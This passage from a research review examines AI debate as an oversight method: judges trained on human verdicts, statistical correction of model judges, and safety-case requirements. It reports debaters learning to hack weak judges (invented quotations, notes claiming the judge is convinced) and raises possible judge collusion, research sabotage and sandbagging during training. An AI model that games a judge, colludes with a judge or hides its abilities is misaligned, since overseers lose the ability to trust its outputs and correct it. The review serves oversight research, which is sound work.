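The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result with best-of-n, which it used in place of training because it takes less compute. For each of 28 questions, it sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated which ones a proposer and a critic would choose if each were trying to win. On programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference on programming problems, grid puzzles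 or formal proofs.

One plausible reason for the disagreement is that reinforcement learning gives a proposer thousands of chances to learn a frozen critic's habits, while best-of-n gives it only the samples drawn for a single question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't capture tricks that carry over between questions, and that it may have put too little pressure on the proposer for the critic's skill to matter. Its finding supports including a frozen critic as a comparison in future training experiments, but not dropping the trained critic.

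### What checkable answers reveal

Researchers can detect hacking in mathematics because they can check answers against a key that the debaters can't influence. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the judge's rewards alone would have suggested that Alice was improving throughout, but she was getting worse when measured against the answer key.

Reward is even less informative in debate, because the game is zero-sum. A steady win rate could mean that neither side is learning or that both are improving at the same pace. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues had Alice from one stage of training play against Bob from earlier and later stages. These matches showed that both had probably stopped improving after about 40% of training. But the matches measure only skill at winning, and without an answer key the researchers couldn't have known whether that skill came from mathematics or from tricks.

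Developers would most want a judge for tasks such as open-ended research, which have no answer key. These tasks may also be easier to hack, since a judge can recalculate a sum but can't check a plausible interpretation of an experiment in the same way. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model, kept out of training, as a substitute for the correct answers. Gao and colleagues used the same arrangement, which can't reveal a flaw that both models share.

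### Why the results may not carry over to people

The answer key, which is independent of the judge, confirms that Alice became more accurate under debate. This doesn't show that debate would have the same effect with human judges, because debaters learn the flaws of the judge they are trained against, and people's flaws differ from a model's.

Some of the failures might not occur with human judges. A person is unlikely to accept a solution because it contains a note saying that the judge is convinced, and someone who suspects an invented quotation can check it against the solution on the same page. If human judges do avoid these failures, the danger of training a single system on human verdicts is smaller than the collapse in the baseline suggests, and part of debate's advantage came from fixing problems that people don't have.

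Other failures might be worse with human judges. Flash Lite could solve most of the problems without help, but few people could, so in that respect most people are closer to the handicapped judge, which the debaters hacked more quickly. People also get tired and find it hard to give up what they already believe. Debaters training against Flash Lite couldn't exploit either weakness, so the experiments can't show whether a critic limited to 150 words would learn to do so.

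There is little direct evidence. Khan and colleagues' reassuring result with human judges involved only best-of-16 selection, not training. A better test would have people judge debates from successive stages of training against a model judge, to see whether and when their verdicts start to differ from the model's. Developers could also use the human verdicts to retrain the model judge before training the debaters much further.

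## Can a judge be trained from a small number of human verdicts?

In 2018, OpenAI proposed training a model on some human verdicts and letting it judge most of the remaining debates. The proposal is one short paragraph, with no estimate of how many verdicts the model would need or how often people would have to supply new ones. It cites earlier work by two of the same researchers for the method.

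### Learning a reward from short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing systems on goals that nobody had written down as a formula. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person can watch, so they trained a second network, the reward predictor, to guess which behaviour a person would prefer.

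Three processes ran at the same time. The system practised and learned from rewards estimated by a predictor. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. The predictor learned from all the choices people had made so far. People judged less than 1% of the system's behaviour.

Each choice took a person three to five seconds. With 700 choices, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true score, on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices each, were more mixed. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 choices, which took less than an hour of human time.

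Human choices were usually somewhat less useful for training than error-free ones. On the Atari games, the predictor often learned about as much from human choices as from 40% fewer choices generated directly from the true score. Christiano and colleagues suspect that human error, inconsistency between workers, and the uneven rate at which workers made choices caused the gap. On Q*bert, the system never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. If so, more choices of the same kind might not have helped much.

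Verdicts on debates take far longer. Barnes and colleagues, who ran the physics debates, hoped judges could decide in ten minutes at most. At that rate, 5,500 verdicts would take more than 900 hours instead of about five.

### The loop applied to debate

Combining the 2018 proposal with the 2017 method gives a loop like this:

1. The debaters argue a large batch of questions.
2. People judge a random sample of the debates.
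3. The model reads the same sample and gives each debate a probability p that a person would pick the first debater. Training brings these probabilities closer to the human verdicts.
4. The model judges the remaining debates, and the debaters train on its verdicts.
5. The improved debaters produce a new batch, and people judge a sample of it. The researchers compare these verdicts with the model's, and only then add them to its training data.

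The order in step 5 matters because a model will look better than it is if researchers test it on verdicts it has learned from.

In step 3, training minimises the loss

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the person picked the first debater and 0 if not. Christiano and colleagues used the same loss for pairs of clips. Suppose the model gives the first debater 80%. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.22 if the person agrees and 1.61 if the person picks the other side. A wrong prediction made at 99% costs 4.61, so the loss strongly discourages overconfidence.

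On average, the loss is lowest when p equals the share of people who would pick the first debater. If a misleading argument would fool 70 out of 100 people, the ideal predictor gives the debater who makes it a 70% chance of being picked. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the method can work on questions without an answer key, but it also copies people's mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that a person chooses at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so no single odd choice can add more than about 3.0 to the loss. The assumption doesn't correct for biases that people share, so if most judges favour the more confident speaker, the predictor will learn to favour that speaker too.

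### Is judging really easier than debating?

OpenAI argues that the predictor can be less capable than the debaters because judging is easier than debating. In Go, for example, a beginner can't tell which of a professional's moves are good, but can count the score at the end and see who won.

Go is a favourable example because, unlike debate, it has an exact scoring rule that no style of play can influence. In Elasky and colleagues' programming debates, one judge dismissed a correct objection that it only had to check. Judging was easier than debating in that case, but still too hard for the judge. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models were more robust when a system optimised against them.

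Predicting human verdicts also requires knowledge of people. A model that understands physics well may recognize that an argument about floating ice is wrong but fail to predict that most people will believe it. So even if judging is easier than debating, predicting other people's judgements may not be.

### Why old verdicts stop being enough

A predictor also has to stay accurate while the debaters change. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when people give all their feedback at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on endlessly. The predictor had learned from early play and captured only part of what makes play good. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the system learns.

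A debate judge could fail in the same way. If every debate in its training data quotes sources accurately, the judge has no examples of how people react to an invented quotation. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiments learned to invent quotations once the researchers weakened the judge. A person who spotted the invention would rule against the critic, but the model would have to guess.

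Keeping feedback fresh needn't require many human verdicts. Christiano and colleagues collected human choices quickly at first and then at a rate inversely proportional to the training time so far, so each doubling of training time required the same number of new choices. This schedule suits a system whose behaviour changes most at the beginning, but it works less well for debate if a debater discovers an effective trick late in training, when people are judging few debates. It would be safer to collect more verdicts whenever the judge model and people start to disagree more.

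Researchers can also try to choose the most useful debates for people to judge. Christiano and colleagues trained three predictors and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. On some tasks, this gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. In debate, this method would miss any trick that fools all three predictors equally.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work mostly analysed the game between two debaters with a known judge and ignored the learning. They treat debate as online learning, in which a learner improves from feedback on one case after another, and show that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the system learns. Training with a predictor that agrees with people in 95% of debates could therefore still produce a large error. They also find cases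 in which an adversarial debate isn't the best way to learn from a judge.

### What researchers have built

Little has been published on judges trained to predict human verdicts on debates. The clearest example is a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts, each with a human judge's choice and confidence. About 10% of the choices may have been wrong, but they kept these in the training data, as a developer without an answer key would have to. The fine-tuned judge was still more accurate than the original model on transcripts held back from training.

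Those 1,611 human verdicts supported about 20,000 model verdicts, or roughly 12 for each human one. In each of two rounds, Arnesen and colleagues used 1,252 questions with two debates per question, and each debate branched into four endings for the judge to score. This reduced the amount of human judging needed, but by much less than in Christiano and colleagues' work, where people saw less than 1% of the behaviour.

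Arnesen and colleagues trained some debaters on how confident the judge was and others only on which of two speeches it preferred. The debaters trained on confidence usually won. Debaters can therefore learn more from a predictor trained on people's confidence as well as their choices.

This experiment tests only part of the 2018 proposal. GPT-4-Turbo was far more capable than the small model it judged, so the results can't show whether a weaker predictor would have been good enough. Arnesen and colleagues also never retrained the judge on their own debaters' transcripts. It seemed to need this, because at the start of consultancy training it sided with the consultant only 36% of the time, although half the consultants were defending the right answer. They suspect that the judge was sceptical because it had learned from people and GPT-4-Turbo, and the new consultant was less skilled or wrote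 differently.

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* mentioned similar work in 2024 on making model judges better proxies for human judges, but Shah and Farquhar's July 2026 update gives no results for such a judge. Kenton and colleagues' August 2026 paper on debate training measured its frozen judge against an answer key, so it doesn't show how well the judge predicts human verdicts.

Studies of judging in general are somewhat encouraging. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared six judges fine-tuned on preference data with the models they came from. Most of the fine-tuned judges applied their criteria more consistently when the answers to a question changed. However, the paper also found human biases in the training data, which a judge could apply consistently too.

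There seems to be no published estimate of how many human verdicts a debate judge needs to stay accurate while debaters train against it. The nearest result is from Aouad and colleagues, who found that the useful amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this holds for debate, collecting ten times as many verdicts at the outset would allow only a little more training.

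### Correcting a model's average with a human sample

Human verdicts are also useful without retraining. A researcher who wants to know how often the honest side wins under a new set of rules can have a model judge many debates and use a small human sample to correct the result.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 debates and picks the honest side as the winner in 80% of them. People and the model then both judge another 100 debates. Judged against the human verdicts, the model wrongly picks the honest side in 10 of these and wrongly fails to pick it in 4. The model's rate is therefore too high by (10 − 4)/100, or 6 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 74%. Statisticians call this kind of correction prediction-powered inference.

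The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance, is

√[0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + (0.14 − 0.06²)/100] ≈ 0.039.

The first term comes from the model's 1,000 verdicts. The second comes from the 100 comparisons, where 0.14 is the share of debates on which the model and people disagreed and 0.06 is the model's average error. With only the 100 human verdicts, the standard error would be √(0.74 × 0.26/100) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. Adding the model's verdicts reduces it to about 3.9 points. About 126 human verdicts alone would give the same standard error, so the 1,000 model verdicts improved precision only as much as 26 more human verdicts would have.

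The gain is small because almost 90% of the remaining variance comes from the 100 comparisons. Even an unlimited number of model verdicts would lower the standard error only to 3.7 points. The same calculation with other error counts shows that closer agreement between the model and people helps much more.

| Model's errors in 100 debates (wrongly credits honest side / wrongly fails to) | Corrected rate | Standard error with the model | Standard error from people alone |
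|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 1 | 78% | 2.4 points | 4.1 points |
| 10 / 4 | 74% | 3.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 15 / 9 | 74% | 5.0 points | 4.4 points |

With four disagreements, the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 310 human verdicts. With 24, the researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this problem by giving the model's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.6, and the standard error falls to about 3.6 points.

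*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out when a model's help is worth paying for. For a given precision, the combined method is cheaper than human verdicts alone if

(√A + √(cD))² < θ(1 − θ).

Here θ is the rate the researcher wants to estimate, and c is the cost of a model verdict divided by the cost of a human one. A measures the variance from the human comparisons, and D measures the variance from the model's verdicts. In the example, A is about 0.136 and D is 0.16, so a model verdict must cost less than about 3% as much as a human one to save money. That should be easy when a person needs ten minutes per verdict. But even a free model would reduce the number of human verdicts needed by only 29%, because people still have to make the comparisons.

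Better statistics can produce a somewhat more accurate estimate from the same human sample. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true rate together with the model's two error rates, and use the human sample to rule out implausible values for those error rates. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. Their method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

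### When the correction goes out of date

Shen and colleagues assume that the cases people label and the cases only the model labels come from the same system. In debate training, this assumption fails as soon as the debaters change.

Suppose the debaters train further and the model now credits the honest side in 90% of new debates. Subtracting the old error of 6 points gives 84%. Another standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the two error rates separately. In the old sample, the model credited the honest side in 70 of the 74 debates where people did (94.6%) and in 10 of the other 26 (38.5%). If those rates still hold, people would credit the honest side in (0.90 − 0.385)/(0.946 − 0.385), or about 92%, of the new debates. Both methods gave 74% for the old sample, but they now differ by 8 points because the first assumes that the 6-point error is unchanged and the second assumes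 that the two rates are. If the debaters have learned to exploit the judge, both estimates may be wrong, and only new human verdicts can show whether they are.

A very small sample can reveal a serious problem. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of AI agents that do more than users asked, had a person check three model judges on ten cases each. The person didn't know the judges' verdicts, and the sample deliberately included borderline cases. One judge matched the person on only seven cases, though the researchers blamed the person's misreading of the instructions. They describe the check as a way to detect a badly miscalibrated judge, not to measure its error rate precisely. Even if a judge matched people on all ten of ten randomly chosen debates, it could still disagree with them on up to a quarter of all debates. Matching them on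 all of a hundred would lower that limit to about 3%.

Correcting the average also doesn't fix the individual rewards that debaters receive. The researcher in the example knows that the model credits the honest side too often, but not which of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong. Subtracting 6 points from every reward would leave debaters with the same incentive to use a trick that works on the model. Removing that incentive requires training the model on human verdicts from debates in which someone tried the trick.

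## Should the final judge be a person or a model?

A model judge trained on human verdicts learns to reproduce people's opinions, including their mistakes. Whether that is a fault depends on the question. In a debate about whether a bridge can carry a certain load, the right answer depends on the bridge's strength, whatever people think. But what people care about helps determine whether a town should spend its money on a bridge or a clinic. OpenAI's 2018 view that judges should eventually be people, or models trained on their judgements, is therefore easier to defend for questions of value than for questions of fact.

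### Facts and values

On a factual question, the judge's job is to reach the correct answer. Researchers can test it on questions with known answers, and if a model is more accurate than people, there is little reason to prefer people. To justify letting a model make the final decision on facts, they would need to show that it stays more accurate than people after debaters have trained against it, on questions like those it will face in use. This is hard to show because debate is meant for questions without known answers.

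A judge trained only on correct answers has no information about what people value. It could learn what the bridge and the clinic would cost and how many lives the clinic would save, but not how much a saved life should count against a shorter journey to work. A prompted judge can draw on the great deal of human writing it has learned from, and a verdict-trained judge can draw on people's decisions, so both still get their information about values from people.

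A person's verdict can misrepresent their values. Someone may vote to build a bridge, then regret it after hearing a new argument. If the goal is to find what people would conclude after careful thought, a model might predict that better than a hurried human judge. Researchers could test this by having groups of people spend weeks on a sample of value questions, then checking whether the model's verdicts or quick human verdicts come closer to the groups' conclusions. If the model's verdicts were closer, that would support delegating such questions to it, but people would have to repeat the test as their values and the questions changed.

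People also disagree with one another. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Suppose 55% of the town wants the clinic. An ideal verdict-trained judge would give the clinic a 55% chance of winning, and a debater trained on that reward would learn to argue for the clinic every time. The same would happen with randomly chosen townspeople as judges, because the debater's average reward would be the same. Someone has to decide how to weigh the views of the other 45%, whether the judge is a person or a model.

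Much of the research avoids this problem by leaving out value questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research. Even so, one of its suggested checks is whether a research paper is "informative relative to the original question", which depends partly on what the reader wanted to know. A developer could let a model settle factual disputes and leave people the disputes that remain once both sides agree on the facts. But debaters might then present a dispute about values as a factual one if they found the model easier to persuade.

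### Accountability and shared errors

Voudouris and colleagues argue that social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe for people to delegate important decisions to other people, and that AI systems are not subject to the same constraints. A human judge can answer questions about a bad decision afterwards and can lose a job or a reputation over it, whereas a model has no comparable stake in the outcome.

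Accountability doesn't require a person to judge every debate. A company can be answerable for the model it appoints as judge, as it is for other equipment. But somebody needs the authority to overrule the model and enough information to know when to do so. A person who approves every verdict without reading the debate has the authority but lacks the information.

Another argument for human judges is that a model judge may share the debaters' errors. If both debaters and the judge learned the same false claim from similar training data, neither debater will challenge it and the judge won't notice. The risk is greatest when one model plays every role. Training a model on its own judgements assumes that its verdict on an answer it has been shown tracks whether the answer is correct. Zhou (2026) reports in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that this assumption fails structurally. A human judge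 is useful here even if less accurate on average, provided the human's errors differ from the models'.

### The weaknesses of human judges

Human judges are expensive and often don't understand the subject. They may also contribute less than their accuracy suggests. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a language model answered hard questions better than either could alone. On the factual questions, people did best when they didn't converse with the model, and each further turn was associated with lower accuracy. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works well while the model is usually right but provides no protection when the model is wrong.

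In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from or into Lojban, an invented language. They saw an answer from GPT-4 and could research it online. GPT-4 also gave half of them questions to guide their research, but this produced no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. In a preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5, the model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could talk to it were right only 69%. People who also saw one argument for each answer reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. Neither experiment tested a debate with several rounds, where an opponent could have pointed out the errors.

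Human judges may also face very persuasive AI systems. Both sides in a debate would be persuasive, so the danger depends on whether persuasiveness helps liars more than honest debaters. Khan and colleagues found that it helped honest debaters more with 2023 models, but their result may not hold for much more persuasive debaters.

Replacing people with models doesn't remove the problem, because models are persuadable too. Oisin Suttle and David Lillis tested model judges in a simulated legal contest built on evidence from real court cases. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle says the models' legal conclusions were "substantially shaped by the arguments presented to them". Debate is pointless if the judge can't be persuaded of anything, so the useful measure is how much further a judge moves towards good arguments than towards bad ones.

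According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a judge must be reliable on the worst claims an adversary can reach, not just on average. Suppose a debate could end on any of 1,000 sub-questions and the judge is right about 99% of them. A dishonest debater who can steer the debate to one of the other ten may win. An honest opponent will try to steer elsewhere, but may not know where the judge's errors are.

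Debaters can look for a fixed model's errors in as many practice debates as the developer will pay for. Practising on people is slower, and people may learn to recognise a trick. But a good verdict-trained judge has learned to predict people's weaknesses, so debaters can also use it to find those weaknesses cheaply.

### What the safety case requires of its judge

A safety case argues, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate and continues to judge and retrain it during use. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and people could hardly judge them all, so the sketch uses a model that simulates human judgement.

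Random errors by this judge should average out over training. The sketch sets limits on both people's systematic errors about the truth and the model's systematic errors about what people would say. If, on the same set of questions, people are systematically wrong on at most 3% and the model differs from them on at most 2%, the model is wrong on at most 5%. Agreement with people is therefore only half of the evidence needed, because a model that perfectly simulated unreliable judges would make the same errors they do.

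Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to measure people's errors. In mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers, but people might do worse on questions that nobody can verify. On those questions, researchers can still test for known biases, though people may also have biases that researchers don't know about. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

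Their main worry about the simulation is that the model might deliberately misrepresent people, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging. Since this model doesn't need superhuman ability, they hope tests could show that it is incapable of such scheming. That evidence would be useful but not sufficient, because a judge can give wrong verdicts without scheming. The small judge in Kenton and colleagues' training experiments did so because it was easy to fool.

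Answering individual questions well isn't enough either, because the judge in the sketch sees only the last sub-question of a debate and could miss the kind of shift in meaning that helped liars in Barnes and colleagues' physics debates. The form of debate that Buhl and colleagues have in mind doesn't include cross-examination, which can expose this trick.

Repeating a debate is another partial safeguard. Before anyone uses a research paper from the agent, the company would run several debates about its quality and accept it only if it passed every time. If the judge wrongly passes a bad paper 10% of the time at random, requiring it to pass three debates reduces the risk to 0.1%, but this doesn't help against a trick that works on the judge every time.

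The case also depends on low stakes. With a perfect training signal, the total damage depends on ρk, where ρ is the most damage a single bad decision can do and k is the number of decisions before the next round of retraining. If a bad decision costs at most £1,000 and retraining happens after every 500 decisions, the company can lose at most £500,000 between rounds. But retraining corrects only the errors the judge catches. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the remaining errors do as much harm as they can, and rely on a sealed data centre to limit that harm.

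On this reasoning, a fallible model could be the final judge if a developer had evidence for both limits on systematic error and could show that no small number of wrong verdicts would cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. Among other gaps, nobody knows how to guarantee that the debaters aren't holding back their best strategies during training.

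### Measuring errors where debaters will find them

A judge with a low average error rate can still be wrong often if debaters seek out the questions it gets wrong. Suppose people are wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters steer half of their debates to those questions. The judge will then be wrong in half of the debates. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises this problem and proposes a partial remedy.

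In the proposal, Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob chooses a set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total, and may replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors in any such set. If ε is 1%, an argument that depends on one human judgement fails, because Bob can replace that judgement. An argument with several independent supports succeeds if Bob would have to replace, say, 4% of all answers to defeat every support.

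Bob can't list a set this large, so a saved copy of him decides whether to reject each question as it comes up. The rules require testing the copy on a random sample of questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many. This adapts the cross-examination technique from the physics debates.

A commenter objected that Bob might always be able to reject the few answers relevant to the dispute, since they would be a tiny share of all possible questions. Alice would then find it very hard to establish anything she couldn't prove without human judgement. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. One reply was that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes give better answers to compare with. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly, a method its proposer admitted "isn't amazing". It would set ε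 by how much caution the system can tolerate and still be useful, rather than by how often people are wrong.

The proposal is written for human judges, but it would apply equally to a model with a known error rate. To compare the two fairly, researchers could run debates to find out which questions trained debaters bring to the judge. They could then give a sample of these questions to expert teams and check the answers of both the model and ordinary human judges against the teams' answers. If the model made clearly fewer errors, and continued to do so as the debaters trained further, there would be a good case for letting it make the final decision on factual questions.

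### How little of a debate the judge has to read

The cost of human judges would matter less if each verdict took very little work. *Debate is efficient with your time* measures this work by debate query complexity, the fewest bits a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict no matter what a dishonest debater does. The bits can come from the question or the debate.

Suppose the answer to a question depends on a calculation with m steps, each of which combines two earlier values by a simple rule such as AND or OR. The debate goes as follows:

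1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob accepts her calculation or points to a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads the location Bob gives, which takes about log₂ m bits.
4. The judge reads Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on, and checks whether they fit the rule.

For a calculation with m steps, the judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. Bob can find a step that exposes Alice if and only if she is wrong. The paper extends this to every problem that debate can efficiently decide. Alice writes out the original judge's whole calculation, and Bob looks for a mistake in it.

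There is also a lower limit on how many bits the judge must inspect. A judge who inspects q bits, choosing each one based on those before it, has fewer than 2^q places to look across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of the n bits in the question, 2^q must exceed n, so q must be more than log₂ n, which is about 20 for a question of a million bits. The paper concludes that about 20 queries are enough for an input of that size "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". This is somewhat too strong. The number needed is tiny compared with the debate, but it grows with the size of the calculation, as the trillion-step example shows.

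Most of the 23 bits only tell the judge where to look, however, so reading them is not the same as making 23 human judgements. The final check is so simple that a short computer program could do it. When a dispute can end this way, as in a fully formal mathematical proof, such a program can be the final judge instead of a person or a language model. Relying on it requires evidence that the program works and that the formal statement means what people intended, which somebody still has to judge.

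Most disputes would end in a less mechanical question, such as whether an experiment supports a conclusion. A judge can get such a question wrong, and if the verdict depends on that one answer, the verdict will be wrong too. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists among its open problems what happens when the judge is an opaque system such as a large language model, and how many queries are needed when some are about human values. Li and colleagues come closer to the second problem by treating human judgement as an oracle that the protocol should consult as seldom as possible, but they define the oracle's answers as correct.

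Even very short judgements add up in training. Arnesen and colleagues used about 20,000 model verdicts in a small experiment, which would have taken people more than 300 hours at one minute each. The theorem makes it more realistic for people to judge a large sample of debates, but probably not every debate in a long training run.

### Human audits of a verdict-trained judge

In the arrangement closest to OpenAI's 2018 proposal, a model trained on verdicts gives most of the verdicts and people check some of them. These checks depend on people paying attention. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the limits of human supervision, points out that an auditor may see cases that are nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure. If five of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, an auditor who approves them all without reading them will be right 99.5% of the time but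 catch none of the errors.

Developers could guard against this by planting debates with known errors among the ones people check. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that auditors should also record their own verdict before they see the model's, because people who know the model's answer may look mainly for reasons to agree with it.

Before letting the model judge without audits, a developer would want a long record showing that alert auditors rarely disagreed with the model across a large enough sample, and that experts usually sided with the model when the auditors did disagree. The record would have to include periods when the debaters were learning new tactics. Even then, it would justify ending the audits only while the debaters stayed the same.

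### Juries and mixed panels

Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose juries as a defence against judge hacking and stress that the jurors should be diverse. Diversity matters because a larger jury is easier to fool when a trick works on most people. If a trick fools each juror with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, it will fool the majority of a three-person jury 65% of the time and the majority of an eleven-person jury 75% of the time. A debater who can choose between tricks will prefer tricks of this kind.

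Suppose a trick fools 90% of people with one background and 20% of everyone else. Three jurors with the vulnerable background will give the wrong majority verdict 97% of the time. If only one of the three has that background, the figure falls to 33%, because the other two jurors usually resist the trick. A varied jury would do little better than a uniform one against a bias that nearly everyone shares.

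In its agenda, UK AISI asks whether pooling verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges or letting judges discuss a case first would help. Voting worked better than discussion in Carro and colleagues' experiments, but their debaters argued for assigned statements and weren't looking for a jury's weak points. A model that replaces a jury should have to beat the jury's collective verdict on debates where somebody is trying to exploit the judge, since beating the average juror is much easier.

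A panel can also combine people with models. Suppose an answer needs the approval of both a person and a model, and a trick fools the person 20% of the time and the model 30% of the time. If these failures are independent, the trick fools both 6% of the time. But the panel also rejects more correct answers. If each judge independently approves 90% of correct answers, the pair approves 81%.

The benefit disappears if the person simply follows the model. UK AISI's agenda asks whether people tend to ignore help from AI systems or follow it too readily, and the answer probably depends on the task and on how accurate people believe the system is. A developer can find out what the person adds by recording the two votes separately and comparing the panel's errors with the model's. If removing the person does not change accuracy on debates designed to fool the model, including debates about errors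 that models tend to share, there is little reason to keep the person on the panel for factual questions.

### People reserved for the hard cases

People could instead judge only the debates on which the model has low confidence. This uses their time well if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. But a model that a debater has hacked may be very confident, and people most need to see those debates. Sending people the cases on which several models disagree would miss any trick that fools all the models. Developers would therefore also need to send people a random sample of the debates that looked easy.

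Hard cases are also the ones people are most likely to get wrong. If a technical dispute is beyond both the model and an ordinary human judge, passing it to the human adds delay and perhaps false confidence. It would make more sense to send it to an expert team, or to treat the answer as unknown and reward neither debater. The form of debate in Buhl and colleagues' sketch similarly returns no answer when small changes in its inputs would alter the result.

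A developer could gradually send fewer factual disputes to people if later expert review found that people's rulings were no better than the model's. This would have to hold in the random sample too, since otherwise the developer would know only that people don't help with the cases the model flags as hard. For disputes about values, though, the model's confidence is at best a prediction of what people would decide, so a high-stakes or unfamiliar choice should go to the people it affects even when the model's confidence is high.
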